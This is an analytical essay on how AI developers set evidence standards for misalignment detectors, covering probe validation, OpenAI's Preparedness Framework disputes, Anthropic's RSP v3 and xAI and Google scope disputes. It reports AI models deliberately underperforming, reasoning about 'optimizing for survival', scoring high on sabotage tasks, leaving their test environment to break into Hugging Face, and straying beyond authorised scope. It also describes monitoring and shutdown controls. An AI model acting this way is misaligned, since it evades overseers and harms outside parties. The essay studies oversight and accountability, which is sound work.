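The combined evidence is much weaker if the signs share a cause. In the British exercise, harmless habits both misled the probes and made the models' written answers look suspicious, so one habit could produce several signs. If all four signs have the same innocent explanation, they count as one, and the probability stays at about 3 percent. If they fall into two pairs, each with its own shared cause, the probability is about 8 percent, just under the threshold. Anyone adding up the evidence therefore has to ask, for each new sign,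 how likely it would be in a sound model that had already shown the earlier ones.

It also matters how many signs staff looked for. If each sign appears in 60 percent of misaligned models and 20 percent of sound ones, finding it still triples the odds of misalignment. Not finding it halves them, because it is missing from 40 percent of misaligned models and 80 percent of sound ones. If staff looked for ten signs and found four, the six absences cancel nearly all of the increase, and the probability of misalignment is about 1.3 percent. A critic who lists only the four signs can make a sound model look alarming, just as a lawyer could have done with the one birth defect that stood out in the Bendectin data, so a sceptical manager is entitled to ask for the whole list.

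### Control over the weights, the money and the timetable

A validation requirement that could be met in principle will still go unmet if the people who want to meet it lack access to the model. A probe has to read what happens inside the model, and the developer holds the weights, the numbers that make up the model. The studies of test models described above used openly available models such as Llama, which researchers can download. The developer can truthfully say that none of this work was done on its own model, but only the developer can arrange such work.

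Testers' findings also depend on the kind of access they have. Szablewski and colleagues got their strongest results by comparing an altered model with the original, but they note that many frontier models have no natural original to compare against. Where an earlier version exists, it is on the developer's servers. In the main round of the British exercise, the investigators could not retrain the models. When the organisers allowed retraining, a single worked example was enough to expose the target model the team had missed, but the team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

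Money and time matter just as much. Suppose validating a probe takes twelve months of work that can be divided evenly among engineers, so one engineer needs a year and six need two months. If the developer releases a new model every three months and the probe must be validated again for each one, staffing determines whether the probe is ever validated for the current model. Validation can fall behind even if nobody opposes it, because another project may seem more urgent every quarter.

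As Casper and colleagues note, much of the research also comes from the companies themselves. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An expert whom the developer asks to judge a probe may well work for a competitor or hope to work for the developer.

Developers have legitimate reasons to restrict access. Every copy of a model's weights held outside the company adds to the risk of theft, and Holden Karnofsky, in his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, wanted developers to guard dangerous models against it. Conversations with customers are private. But a developer can have good reasons to refuse a particular request for access and still be at fault for demanding evidence that outsiders could produce only with that access.

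### Raising the bar after the alarm

Suppose the managers had avoided these problems by writing down, a year earlier, that a probe counts as validated if it flags fewer than 5 percent of an agreed set of sound test models. The probe passes, then flags the company's flagship model a month before launch. Engineers now examine the probe more closely than anyone has before and discover that the test had included no long conversations. The flaw is real, so the managers require a new test.

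Nobody would have examined the probe so closely if it had cleared the model. Suppose close scrutiny turns up what looks like a serious flaw in 60 percent of probes, good and bad alike. If engineers scrutinise the probe only after an alarm, they discard 60 percent of correct alarms and none of the mistaken all-clears. A probe that catches 90 percent of misaligned models then leads to action on only 36 percent of them.

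Changing the cutoff afterwards has a similar effect. In the AgentDecept experiment, tightening the tolerated false-alarm rate from 2 percent to 1 percent would have removed two-thirds of the correct alarms. Someone might choose 1 percent because it is a round number, but someone who already knew which runs the probe had flagged could choose it because it would remove those alarms, much as Philip Morris wanted a minimum effect size larger than any that researchers had found for secondhand smoke.

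Some critics think the whole AI industry has let its standards drift in this way. They propose "retroactive if-then commitments", based on what they think a sensible commitment would have said in 2020: development should pause if AI shows what looks like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, or pretends to be aligned. Models have since done these things or come close. The critics conclude that developers should act as if they had signed such a commitment, and pause at least until safety researchers agree on the necessary safeguards and developers have put them in place. They care little whether a model has strictly met the trigger, because they think developers should pause when a system looks potentially dangerous.

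The exercise usefully reminds people what would once have alarmed them, but the proposal has serious weaknesses. Nobody signed the 2020 commitment, and anyone drafting it today knows what has happened since, so they can choose a trigger that models have already met. Another author in 2020 might have required deception that caused harm in ordinary use. The words "what looks like" would also cover a model playing a part in a staged test, and much of the evidence comes from such tests. Taylor and colleagues mention that the scheming other researchers had observed took place in crafted scenarios. The bar has therefore risen since 2020 partly because researchers have learned more about reflexes, role-play and beliefs.

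The weakest part of the proposal is its condition for ending the pause. AI safety researchers may never agree on which safeguards are necessary, so a pause that depends on their agreement might never end. The proposal would hold developers to the kind of impossible standard that its supporters complain about.

Supporters of if-then commitments also disagree about what the commitments were for. Some say they always saw them as groundwork for regulation, with escape clauses, not as a promise that a company would stop on its own. A developer who shared that view could sincerely deny having changed the terms. The retroactive argument is stronger against a company that wrote its trigger down, because others can compare the text with its later conduct.

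### How much bad faith this takes

Raising a written validation standard more than once after an alarm is hard to explain unless the company at least partly wants to avoid the pause. Restricting access is more ambiguous, since a company can understaff and underfund the validation work without intending to. The other five ways require no bad faith, only scientific habit, several departments with separate concerns and a launch schedule.

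Commercial pressure works mainly by influencing which sincere objections prevail. People in any large company will honestly disagree about a probe. Everyone with a launch to protect will support those who want more testing, while those who think the evidence is already good enough are asking colleagues to lose money. Because work continues by default, a single objection that the managers accept is enough to prevent the pause. If each of the seven objections is sincerely raised in 30 percent of cases, independently of the others, the chance that at least one comes up is 92 percent. At 10 percent each, it is 52 percent.

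The managers may have adopted the 95 percent rule in good faith, without knowing that it required 3,100 sound models. Once a staff member shows them the calculation, they know that the promise cannot bind while the rule stands, and they have to defend any decision to keep it.

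## What AI developers have done, and how to tell an honest demand from an evasive one

A developer with honest doubts about a detector and a developer playing for time may ask for the same study in the same words. Outsiders can't see the motive, but they can often see how the developer set its standard of proof and what it does while it waits. Six questions cover most of that:

- Did the developer write the bar down before the evidence arrived?
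- Does the same bar apply to reassuring evidence?
- Can anyone meet the bar with tests that exist now?
- Does the developer pay for those tests and give testers the access they need?
- Does any safeguard apply in the meantime?
- Is there an end date?

### Why these questions help

A standard of evidence set before the results exist is hard to abuse, because nobody can tailor it to exclude a particular result. If a developer later finds that its test was flawed, it should change the test. If the change is honest, the developer will also re-examine the models that passed, because a flaw that casts doubt on findings of misalignment usually casts doubt on passing results too.

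The question about reassuring evidence has some arithmetic behind it. The probe in the earlier example flagged 67 models out of 1,000, and 27 percent of those were misaligned. Of the 933 it passed, 2 were misaligned, or about 0.2 percent. Weighted by how often each result occurs, the two figures average back to the 2 percent that the managers started with:

(67 × 27% + 933 × 0.2%) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 2%

The same holds for any test. If an alarm would leave the managers' estimate at 2 percent because nobody has validated the probe, a clean result must leave it there too. Managers who dismiss the probe's alarms but cite its clean results when they want to launch are making a mistake, whatever their motives.

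A standard of evidence that nobody can meet, such as one that requires thousands of models known to be sound, may be a scientist's honest estimate of what certainty would take. An honest scientist would normally also say what weaker evidence would justify for now. A cruder check is whether the developer provides the money and access that the study needs. If a developer keeps asking for a study that only it can commission, and doesn't commission it, it probably doesn't want the result very much.

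A safeguard that applies until validation is finished also gives the developer an incentive to finish it. Suppose validating a probe costs 100 units, and the developer must run a flagged model without internet access until the work is done, at a cost of 10 units a week. Finishing ten weeks sooner then saves as much as the validation costs. Without the restriction, validation costs 100 units and might lead to a pause, so a manager has a strong incentive to postpone it. An end date has a similar effect if there are consequences when it passes.

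A developer can answer no to several of these questions through inexperience, so its answers are better evidence of its motives once somebody has pointed out the problem. If it can answer yes to all six, its motives hardly matter, because the commitment will bind it anyway.

### OpenAI's measurability rule

Under the current version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, a risk becomes a "tracked category", with thresholds and required safeguards, only if it meets five criteria. The criteria, which are based partly on Meta's framework, are that the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what older tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Measurable" means that OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for harm.

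In 2025 OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework to track biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, but made long-range autonomy a research category. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without a person directing it. An earlier version of the framework had tracked autonomy as part of a wider category. OpenAI said it made the change because its account of how the harm might happen was not yet mature enough.

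Requiring measurability is reasonable, since people mostly end up arguing over a threshold that nobody can test for. But the rule also means that a risk can stay outside the binding part of the framework because the science of measuring it is young, however bad the harm might be. OpenAI avoids this problem elsewhere in the same document. If a model might be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI plans either to find a better way of testing it or to assume a conservative upper bound on its abilities, a rule that works without a validated detector. OpenAI could have written a similar rule for autonomy, under which a model counts as autonomous until tests show otherwise.

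### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, with the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a report on its tests and risks. OpenAI had to judge two abilities that it could not measure with confidence, and it resolved the doubt in opposite directions.

OpenAI tested cyber ability with hacking puzzles, searches for flaws in real web applications, and attacks on simulated networks. GPT-5.3-Codex was its first model to pass the thresholds on all three tests. It completed 12 of the 15 network scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. But it solved none of the realistic multi-stage scenarios set by Irregular, an outside security lab. OpenAI regarded passing its own three tests as necessary but not sufficient for "High", the level at which the framework requires extra safeguards. It still classed the model as High,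 writing that it did not have "definitive evidence" but could not rule the ability out.

The other ability was long-range autonomy. The framework calls for safeguards against misalignment before a model with High cyber ability is used at large scale inside the company. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had recently realised this wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, but also that it had no robust evaluations for this ability and was relying on proxies, such as a test of command-line work.

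The framework gives some support to each reading. Its description of the risk contains the phrase "in conjunction with", but the list of required safeguards beside it has no such condition. An appendix supports the critics' reading. It lists five claims by which OpenAI could show that it had dealt with the danger of a misaligned model, and one is that tests show the model can't act autonomously. If a model without autonomy needed no such safeguards, OpenAI would hardly have needed to list that claim.

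On the critics' reading, OpenAI had to show that the model could not act alone for long, while on OpenAI's reading, somebody had to show that it could. No robust test could show either, so the choice of reading settled the dispute without anyone learning more about the model.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It said proxy evaluations had not shown long-range autonomy, and internal experts, including the group that oversees the framework, had confirmed the finding. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this autonomy, because an earlier and weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing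 tasks autonomously. It also said that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

Some of the evidence in the system card supports OpenAI. In Irregular's tests, the model often gave up or asked for hints, against its instructions, and testers had to make it resume. Other evidence counts against OpenAI's position. OpenAI described the network results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government testing centre saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis. None of this amounts to a whole attack without human direction, but OpenAI had set no threshold for how much would be enough.

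The model also showed warning signs. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that the model seldom acted covertly but sometimes deliberately underperformed on biology or chemistry questions. In some cases it reasoned explicitly about "optimizing for survival". When testers instructed it to sabotage another model, it scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo cautioned that this gain may weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model is unable to do. OpenAI had used that kind of argument to justify leaving out the safeguards.

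OpenAI did have some protection in place. For five months it had run a system that reviewed its staff's use of such models after the fact. OpenAI conceded that this was not an adequate safeguard, because it could not prevent harm, but said the results suggested that the model had a low propensity for misalignment. These positions can be consistent, because a review that can't prevent misbehavior can still show that it is rare. But that depends on how much the review misses, and OpenAI published no miss rate in the card.

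The charge of evasion is only partly fair. OpenAI itself disclosed the ambiguity on the day of the release and admitted that its monitoring was weak, which a company trying to hide the gap would probably not have done. But it resolved the ambiguity in its own favour at launch and gave no date for a better test of autonomy or a clearer rule.

### After the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They reportedly worked on their own for days (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said such a model "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were now. The incident shows a danger of waiting for a robust test, because the most convincing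 evidence of autonomy came from a break-in at another company, but it does not prove the Midas Project right about February, because these models were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex.

Several experts told Nolan that the models also seemed to have reached "Critical", the framework's highest cyber level. OpenAI had promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified suitable safeguards. It did not say whether the models had reached the level, but said it would publish a technical report. Johnston thought that, on a plain reading, they had, but conceded that the wording was open to dispute. The threshold requires a model to find exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the ones in the incident were severe enough.

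OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026). It had paused one stage of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It had also expanded the monitoring described earlier, which allows 30 minutes to show that a serious alert is false. Probes check every piece of text as a model produces it. This monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July incident. OpenAI doesn't have to measure a model's autonomy before applying it.

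The table puts the six questions to the safeguards that OpenAI held back in February and to the monitoring it introduced by August.

| Question | Misalignment safeguards, February 2026 | Monitoring rule, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bar written before the evidence? | The requirement was, but OpenAI explained the autonomy condition only at release | No, it followed the July incident, but it applies to later alerts |
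| Same bar for reassuring evidence? | No. Proxies were enough to treat autonomy as absent | No, but the doubt counts against continuing |
| Can existing tests meet it? | OpenAI had no robust test | Usually, since staff can check what a model did |
| Does the developer pay and permit? | Partly. Apollo, Irregular and two government bodies tested the model | Yes, at about 20 percent of the computing cost of what it monitors |
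| Safeguard in the meantime? | Monitoring after the fact | Sealed test environments, and a pause if doubt remains |
| End date? | None | 30 minutes |

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through the new system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the models left the test environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test itself, on an incident it already knew about. In September, a model in training gained access to the internet, which nobody had planned. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

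OpenAI published no error rates for its probes in August, but the design can work even if the probes make many errors. Suppose a million stretches of activity include 10 real violations, and the probe catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. That makes about 10,000 false alarms, so roughly one flag in 1,100 is right. Automated investigators then look at every flag, clear 99 percent of the false ones and keep 8 of the 9 real ones. Staff receive about 108 alerts, 8 of them real. A manager who required alarms to be right 95 percent of the time would never have switched on this system, though it would catch 8 of the 10 violations with about a hundred wasted reviews.

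OpenAI's written policy has not caught up with its practice. In May 2026, it published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices fit new laws, and called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. It said in the August post that it would develop the Preparedness Framework further, and in late September it was still working on rules to codify its safety documentation. By early December, it appears not to have released a successor to the April 2025 version. OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year, which doesn't oblige it to change anything. So the wording it called ambiguous in February is apparently still in place ten months later, and it is unclear whether California's law covers practices OpenAI has announced only in blog posts. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complained in 2025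 that nobody could tell what level of assurance the misalignment safeguards required, and that complaint still applies.

### Acting on weak evidence

Developers have also acted several times on evidence that would fail a strict standard of proof. OpenAI did so when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as a High cyber risk, and again with the safeguards it added. A monitor checked conversations for dangerous cyber requests and could block the model's reply. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, 37 percent of its flags on users' prompts and 24 percent of its flags on the model's replies were correct. OpenAI wrote that it had chosen to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible and accepted that it would sometimes block harmless ones. The invented probe in the earlier example was right 27 percent of the time, which its developer's managers found disappointing. A company that accepts such rates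 from a misuse monitor cannot reject them in principle for misalignment, though it can fairly reply that blocking one answer is far less disruptive than pausing a training run.

OpenAI accepted more disruption with Astra, the model that followed GPT-5.6 Sol. On August 7 it determined that Astra "may" have Critical cyber ability, more than three weeks before it announced that the model had reached the threshold. It applied its strictest security rules at once. As of August 18, many tasks that used Astra were still on hold until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, though others continued. The 2025 framework called for OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI did not say in the August post whether the new controls met that standard.

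The September incident led to a wider stop. According to IT Home's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after one of them gained limited internet access. OpenAI has since built a control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, without relying on each project to provide its own switch.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI wrote in November that it was holding back models like this one when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The test results are evidence of misalignment in the ordinary sense, and OpenAI gave up a planned release over them without waiting for anyone to validate a detector. This is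 the strongest evidence against the view that developers will always demand more proof. But OpenAI made the decision at its own discretion, because the framework contains no threshold for staying within scope. Outsiders therefore cannot check what result would have led OpenAI to release the model, or whether it would decide the same way under more pressure.

OpenAI has been fairly open about the limits of such tests. In *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, it acknowledged that it relies on proxies because nobody can put a model in every possible situation. One of its studies looked at models that often try to guess what a test is measuring. They respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they behaved better because they were being tested. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in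 real use. OpenAI also tracks signs of misalignment during training and considers them when deciding whether to continue a run. That September, it had published six reports of concerning behaviour from the previous six months, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*.

It has also begun to permit and pay for outside tests. Under the agreement described earlier, Apollo has a team of six inside OpenAI with access to unreleased models and training data. The team will look for attempts at subversion during internal use and check three other claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests do not elicit it, and that a model's reasoning would reveal it. The terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, allow Apollo to publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm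 something, Apollo can say so.

### Anthropic and the pressure to find nothing

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to match levels of ability with required safeguards, and many readers understood it as a promise to stop if the company could not provide them. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) explains why version 3 dropped that promise in February. He had joined Anthropic full-time a year earlier and led the rewrite.

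Under the old policy, a model that crossed the next thresholds for weapons or for automating AI research would have needed protection against theft by state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without stopping or nearly stopping development, perhaps for years. He does not think that Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities".

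This is rare first-hand testimony that a drastic consequence can distort how a company judges evidence. Karnofsky is not neutral, because his account justifies abandoning a promise he wanted to abandon. But the admission reflects badly on his employer, and it fits what one would expect when a promise has one trigger and one drastic response.

Karnofsky's other main argument concerns what he calls the "grey zone". In May 2025 Anthropic took another precaution without proof, activating stricter protections against helping people make chemical or biological weapons because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Suppose a good case for low risk means a probability below 1 percent and a compelling case for high risk means one above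 50 percent. Between those figures, a developer must stop if it has to prove safety but may continue if its critics have to prove danger. Karnofsky expects Anthropic to remain in that range for a long time. If he is right, who bears the burden of proof will matter more than the exact standard of proof.

Version 3 separates what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do from what it will do alone. It recommends that all developers be required to argue, in something like a safety case, that their risks are low. Anthropic itself promises Risk Reports on the current level of risk and a Roadmap of safety goals that it can revise. If it goes ahead with a high-risk model, it must explain in a Risk Report how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it did to alert the public and regulators. Karnofsky mentions no finding of misalignment that would oblige Anthropic to stop.

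Karnofsky argues that the reports will be more honest because an unwelcome conclusion doesn't force the company to do anything drastic. That is plausible, since a company that doesn't have to act on a finding has little reason to dispute it. But the finding then protects people only if the company chooses to act. The alternative is to keep the required response and have someone outside the company make the finding. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy requires outside review only once models reach a very high level of ability, although Anthropic says it aims to start earlier. Karnofsky defends the delay by arguing that a careless reviewer could make damaging claims that the company would struggle to rebut without revealing secrets. Impartial reviewers are also hard to find, partly because Anthropic's employees are potential donors to the non-profits that might do the work.

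A commenter on the post disputed the idea that people had misread the old policy. The commenter said that Anthropic employees had told them on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company, and that their own warning that protection against state-backed hackers was out of reach was widely dismissed. The commenter accepted that the text always allowed revision but said the change still broke a promise in a meaningful sense. If that account is accurate, the old policy included a requirement that some outsiders could see was unreachable, and staff kept citing the policy as proof of seriousness.

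### Disputes over scope at xAI and Google DeepMind

A clear, measurable bar doesn't guarantee that a company will act on the result. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI published a limit on dishonesty in August 2025, set at 50 percent on the MASK test. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent.

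Gallagher's article is the Midas Project's own account, so it presents the accuser's side. The xAI case is still instructive, because xAI had set the bar in advance and had run the test. xAI argued that its promise did not cover this model, much as OpenAI argued that its promise did not cover a model without long-range autonomy. It did not dispute the evidence. The six questions are about proof and would not catch this, so a reader of any conditional commitment should also ask who decides which models it covers.

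At Google, the dispute was over whether existing safety evaluations covered an updated model. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which scored 84.6 percent on a difficult reasoning test, against 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had also done further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on 3.1 Pro all along.

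The inference may be wrong, and the case concerns ability rather than misalignment, but it illustrates why the standard for reassuring evidence matters. A developer that insists on validating a deception probe again for each new model can't comfortably rely on an older model's clean results.

### What the record shows about motive

No developer appears to have found clear evidence of misalignment and then refused to act on it because the method used to find it had not been validated. The nearest case is GPT-5.3-Codex, where OpenAI made safeguards depend on an ability it had no robust way to measure. According to the public record, developers have also taken precautions that required time and money, including the stops at OpenAI in August and September.

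None of the documents described here shows that an AI developer set, raised or kept a standard of proof in order to delay. None resembles the tobacco industry's internal memos. Karnofsky's account comes closest, but he describes an incentive and denies that it changed any decision. Gallagher also blames the system more than the people in it, since companies that write their own rules and judge their own compliance will tend to find in their own favour. On that view, critics can show that the arrangement is bad without proving intent.

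The absence of such a document is weak evidence that nobody had the intent, because the tobacco companies' files became public largely through lawsuits, and AI developers have faced few comparable ones. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", and that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The complaint may quote internal documents, and the court may order OpenAI to hand over more. Even if Bonta proves all of this, he will have shown that OpenAI took risks for the sake of speed, not that it demanded proof in bad faith.
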